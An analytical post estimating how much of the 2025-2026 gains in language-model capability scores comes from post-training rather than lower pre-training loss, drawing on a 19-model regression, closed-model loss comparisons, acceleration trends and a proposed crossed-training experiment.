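At a fixed pre-training loss, open-weight reasoning models gained about 7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between January 2025 and July 2026. The best open-weight models, whatever their loss, improved about twice as fast. OpenAI's models seem to have gained more than 7 points a year while their loss barely changed. The gains at fixed or nearly fixed loss may not come from post-training alone, because some mid-training, distillation and longer reasoning can also raise a model's score without lowering its loss.

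### A regression on 19 open models

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made the most direct estimate while working at the research group Aether. The study took every open reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. That left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted a linear formula to their scores:

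ECI = a + b × L + c × t

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ECI | score of the finished model |
| L | pre-training loss of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers |
| t | release date of the finished model, in years |
| a | a constant that sets the overall level |
| b | change in score per unit of loss, among models released on the same date (negative, since lower loss is better) |
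| c | points gained per year, among models with the same loss |

Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the 19 scores (R² = 0.90). The estimate for c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

Suppose two base models have the same loss, and a finished version of the first scores 140 when it is released in March 2025. The formula predicts that a finished version of the second, released in March 2026, would score 146.9. The interval for the average trend runs from 144.8 to 149.0, but a single model's score can fall outside it. If the second base model's loss were instead 0.05 lower, and b were −100 (an invented value), the prediction would rise by another 5 points.

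For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open reasoning models and found a trend of 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Small changes to the method hardly affected this ratio. Larger changes, such as using models from only one company, affected it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars.

### Why the other 48% isn't pre-training's share

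The two rates come from different groups of models. The 6.9 is an average over all 19 models, including small ones that never set a record, while the 13.3 follows only the best model at each date. The remaining 6.4 points are the effect of lower loss only if the formula also holds for the record-setters. Without that assumption, the rates don't support crediting 52% of the progress to post-training and 48% to pre-training.

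Even then, each part would include several kinds of improvement.

| Improvement | Where most of the gain would appear |
|---|---|
| Larger base model, or more and better pre-training text | loss |
| Mid-training that improves prediction of ordinary text or code | loss |
| Mid-training that mainly makes reinforcement learning (RL) work better | date |
| Better or longer RL | date |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | date |
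| Longer reasoning on each question | date |
| Tuning a model to the benchmarks | date |

Mid-training can appear in both parts because published base models have often been through it already. Distillation is harder to classify, because a small model that learns from a stronger one's answers gains from the stronger model's pre-training while its own base model's loss stays the same. The date coefficient would also include any improvement in how well models use extra output tokens, which METR has suggested is why capability and loss diverge at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions some evidence that developers tune open models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones, so part of the 6.9 points may not be general capability.

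Loss and release date are also correlated, since newer base models usually predict text better. If every 2026 model had the same loss, and every 2025 model had a loss 0.05 higher, no regression could separate the two effects. Ivanov's sample can separate them partly because its models vary so much in size. A small new model can have the same loss as a large old one, and the difference between their scores then helps determine c.

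A small new model and a large old one with the same pre-training loss differ in more than their post-training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a task. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, more pre-training text increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL more consistently than more parameters did. If language models work the same way, a small model trained on a lot of text would gain more from RL than a large model with the same loss and less text. The regression would attribute that advantage to the date, though it came from pre-training.

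Errors in measuring the loss would also tend to increase c, because the release date would then reflect some of the differences in base model quality that the measured loss misses. This is probably a small problem here, because Ivanov got nearly the same result with web text, code and other material.

### Closed models at nearly constant loss

Ivanov's result may not hold for closed models, but loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. GPT-5.2's loss was also close to that of these earlier models. The report also says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 version (commonly called 3.6) and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the index. The next table uses Epoch AI's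 scores instead, so that all the gains are on one scale.

| Models with similar loss | Time between releases | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 months | 18.3 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 months | 11.8 | 17 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 | 12 months | 10.6 | 11 |

The first two comparisons include the change from ordinary models to reasoning models. Ivanov's estimate excludes it because all 19 models in the sample already reasoned at length. The switch to reasoning can itself produce a large gain. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and released them less than four weeks apart, yet R1 scores 6.6 points higher. That gap is about as much as Ivanov's models gained in a year, and it may understate the effect of reasoning training because V3 had already learned from an early version of R1.

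The comparison between o1 and GPT-5.2 is the closest to Ivanov's, because both are reasoning models. OpenAI gained about 11 points in a year with little help from lower pre-training loss. That is roughly three-quarters of the 14-point trend for the best models from all companies. If the errors in the two scores went in opposite directions, the gain could be as small as 8 points or as large as 14. OpenAI was putting much of its effort into RL at the time, so its rate may show how fast a company can improve when it concentrates on post-training.

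With GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead improved the base model. According to oaoage, GPT-4.5 had a pre-training loss of about 0.876, lower than o3's, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The better base model did help, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, but o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points with almost no change in loss.

### The faster pace since 2024

Trends in the index show when progress sped up, though they can't hold loss fixed. Epoch AI got its rate of 6 points a year by fitting a straight line to the ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and its rate of 14 points a year by fitting another to the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini onwards.

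When the first reasoning models appear on 12 September 2024, the newer line starts at 137.3, nearly 5 points above the older line's value of about 132.6. By 9 June 2026, the newer line reaches 162.0, about 29 points above that older value. The older pace would have added about 11 of those points. Of the other 18, nearly 5 come from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

We can't attribute 18 of the 29 points to post-training. The older pace already included gains from post-training, and the faster one includes gains from the large pre-training runs that Kourabi and Patel credit for much of the progress at Google, Anthropic and xAI.

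Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, but this is only weak evidence that something other than reasoning models started it. The whole 90% interval (March 2023 to August 2024) comes before the first reasoning models, but the analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it allowed for a change in slope but not a jump. The newer pair of lines would cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a jump in September that year can look like a change in slope several months earlier.

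It is harder to say which part of the change to reasoning models mattered, because Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more RL, more test-time compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measures on which progress did accelerate depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. We would expect this pattern if RL was the main cause, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration there.

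The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, because the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions. A rise from 130 to 140 needn't represent as much progress as a rise from 140 to 150. The post adds that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure. If so, the ECI and METR's time horizon might both accelerate in 2024 because of a shared measurement flaw, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of faster progress than it seems.

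### Two companies that sped up at different times

Based on trends in model progress, nostalgebraist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, because that is when each began using large-scale RL. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the help its researchers get from coding agents. But nobody explained OpenAI's similar acceleration that way, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024.

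The RL explanation is simple and fits the flat loss at OpenAI, but it fits Anthropic's scores less well. On Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released four months earlier. Over the next five months, up to Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best score rose by less than 3 points. So Anthropic seems to have had its first jump from reasoning training in February 2025, well before the acceleration that nostalgebraist describes. The RL explanation can still be right if the first use of RL caused the earlier jump and a big increase in the amount of RL caused the later acceleration.

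dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from a new and larger model family, Mythos. In this account, the scores jumped when Mythos arrived, then rose at 1.63 times the earlier pace, partly because Anthropic used the model in its own research. That would give pre-training more of the credit, since a larger model usually starts from a better base.

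Anthropic's Opus models allow a rough check of dprkay's view that the larger Mythos family explains part of the doubling, because they exclude Mythos. On Epoch AI's scores, Opus models gained about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5, and 17.5 a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. The second rate is only 1.3 times the first, which supports dprkay's view. But the second rate depends on two scores, each with an interval of about five points, so the true ratio could easily be below 1 or close to 2.

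According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepts that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but thinks the gain is probably too small to cause a large acceleration. Todd also thinks one striking result on agentic tasks might reflect an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute.

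These explanations can all be partly true. AI help differs from RL or a larger model because researchers can use it to improve any stage. Even if METR is right, AI help still improves the model only through better pre-training, mid-training, post-training or use of test-time compute.

### An experiment that would separate the stages

Regressions and trends are both limited because developers nearly always combine their newest base model with their newest post-training, so there is little data from released models on other combinations. A better experiment would apply several generations of post-training to each of several generations of base model. Here is an invented result, in ECI points.

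| | Post-training from 2024 | Post-training from 2025 | Post-training from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model from 2024 | 130 | 138 | 142 |
| Base model from 2025 | 133 | 143 | 149 |
| Base model from 2026 | 137 | 150 | 160 |

The public would see only the models on the diagonal, with scores of 130, 143 and 160. The other six cells show where the 30-point gain came from. New post-training on the old base model adds 12 points, old post-training on the new base model adds 7, and the other 11 appear only when both are new. In this case, the best post-training of 2026 would close 40% of the gap for a base model from 2024, so the claim that it closes less than half would be true, but a new base model with old post-training would close only 23%.

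Several choices would affect whether the result could be trusted:

- **Training data.** The post-training data for each year must exclude answers from newer models.
- **Practice problems.** Researchers should choose RL problems for each base model by the same rule, such as a success rate between 10% and 90%. A fixed set would favour the base models it suits best.
- **Length of reasoning.** Every model should be tested at several limits on output tokens, so that longer reasoning doesn't count as better training.
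- **Mid-training.** The base models should be copies saved before mid-training. Crossing three versions of mid-training with the other two factors would take 27 combinations instead of nine.
- **Repeated runs.** RL results vary by chance, and the researchers need to know by how much before they interpret a difference of a few points.

Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Runwal and colleagues applied one mid-training and RL recipe to several base models. Hugh Zhang applied modern post-training to GPT-2, an old base model, but used worked solutions from a much stronger model. Patel and Han tested old and new model recipes on both old and new data, but only in pre-training.

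A company that has kept its old base models wouldn't have to repeat any pre-training, but nine full runs of recent post-training would be expensive. The four corner cells would be enough to show how much of the gain comes from each change alone and how much needs both. The company has already built two of those four models, so it would only need to run the latest post-training on the 2024 base model and the 2024 post-training on the latest base model.
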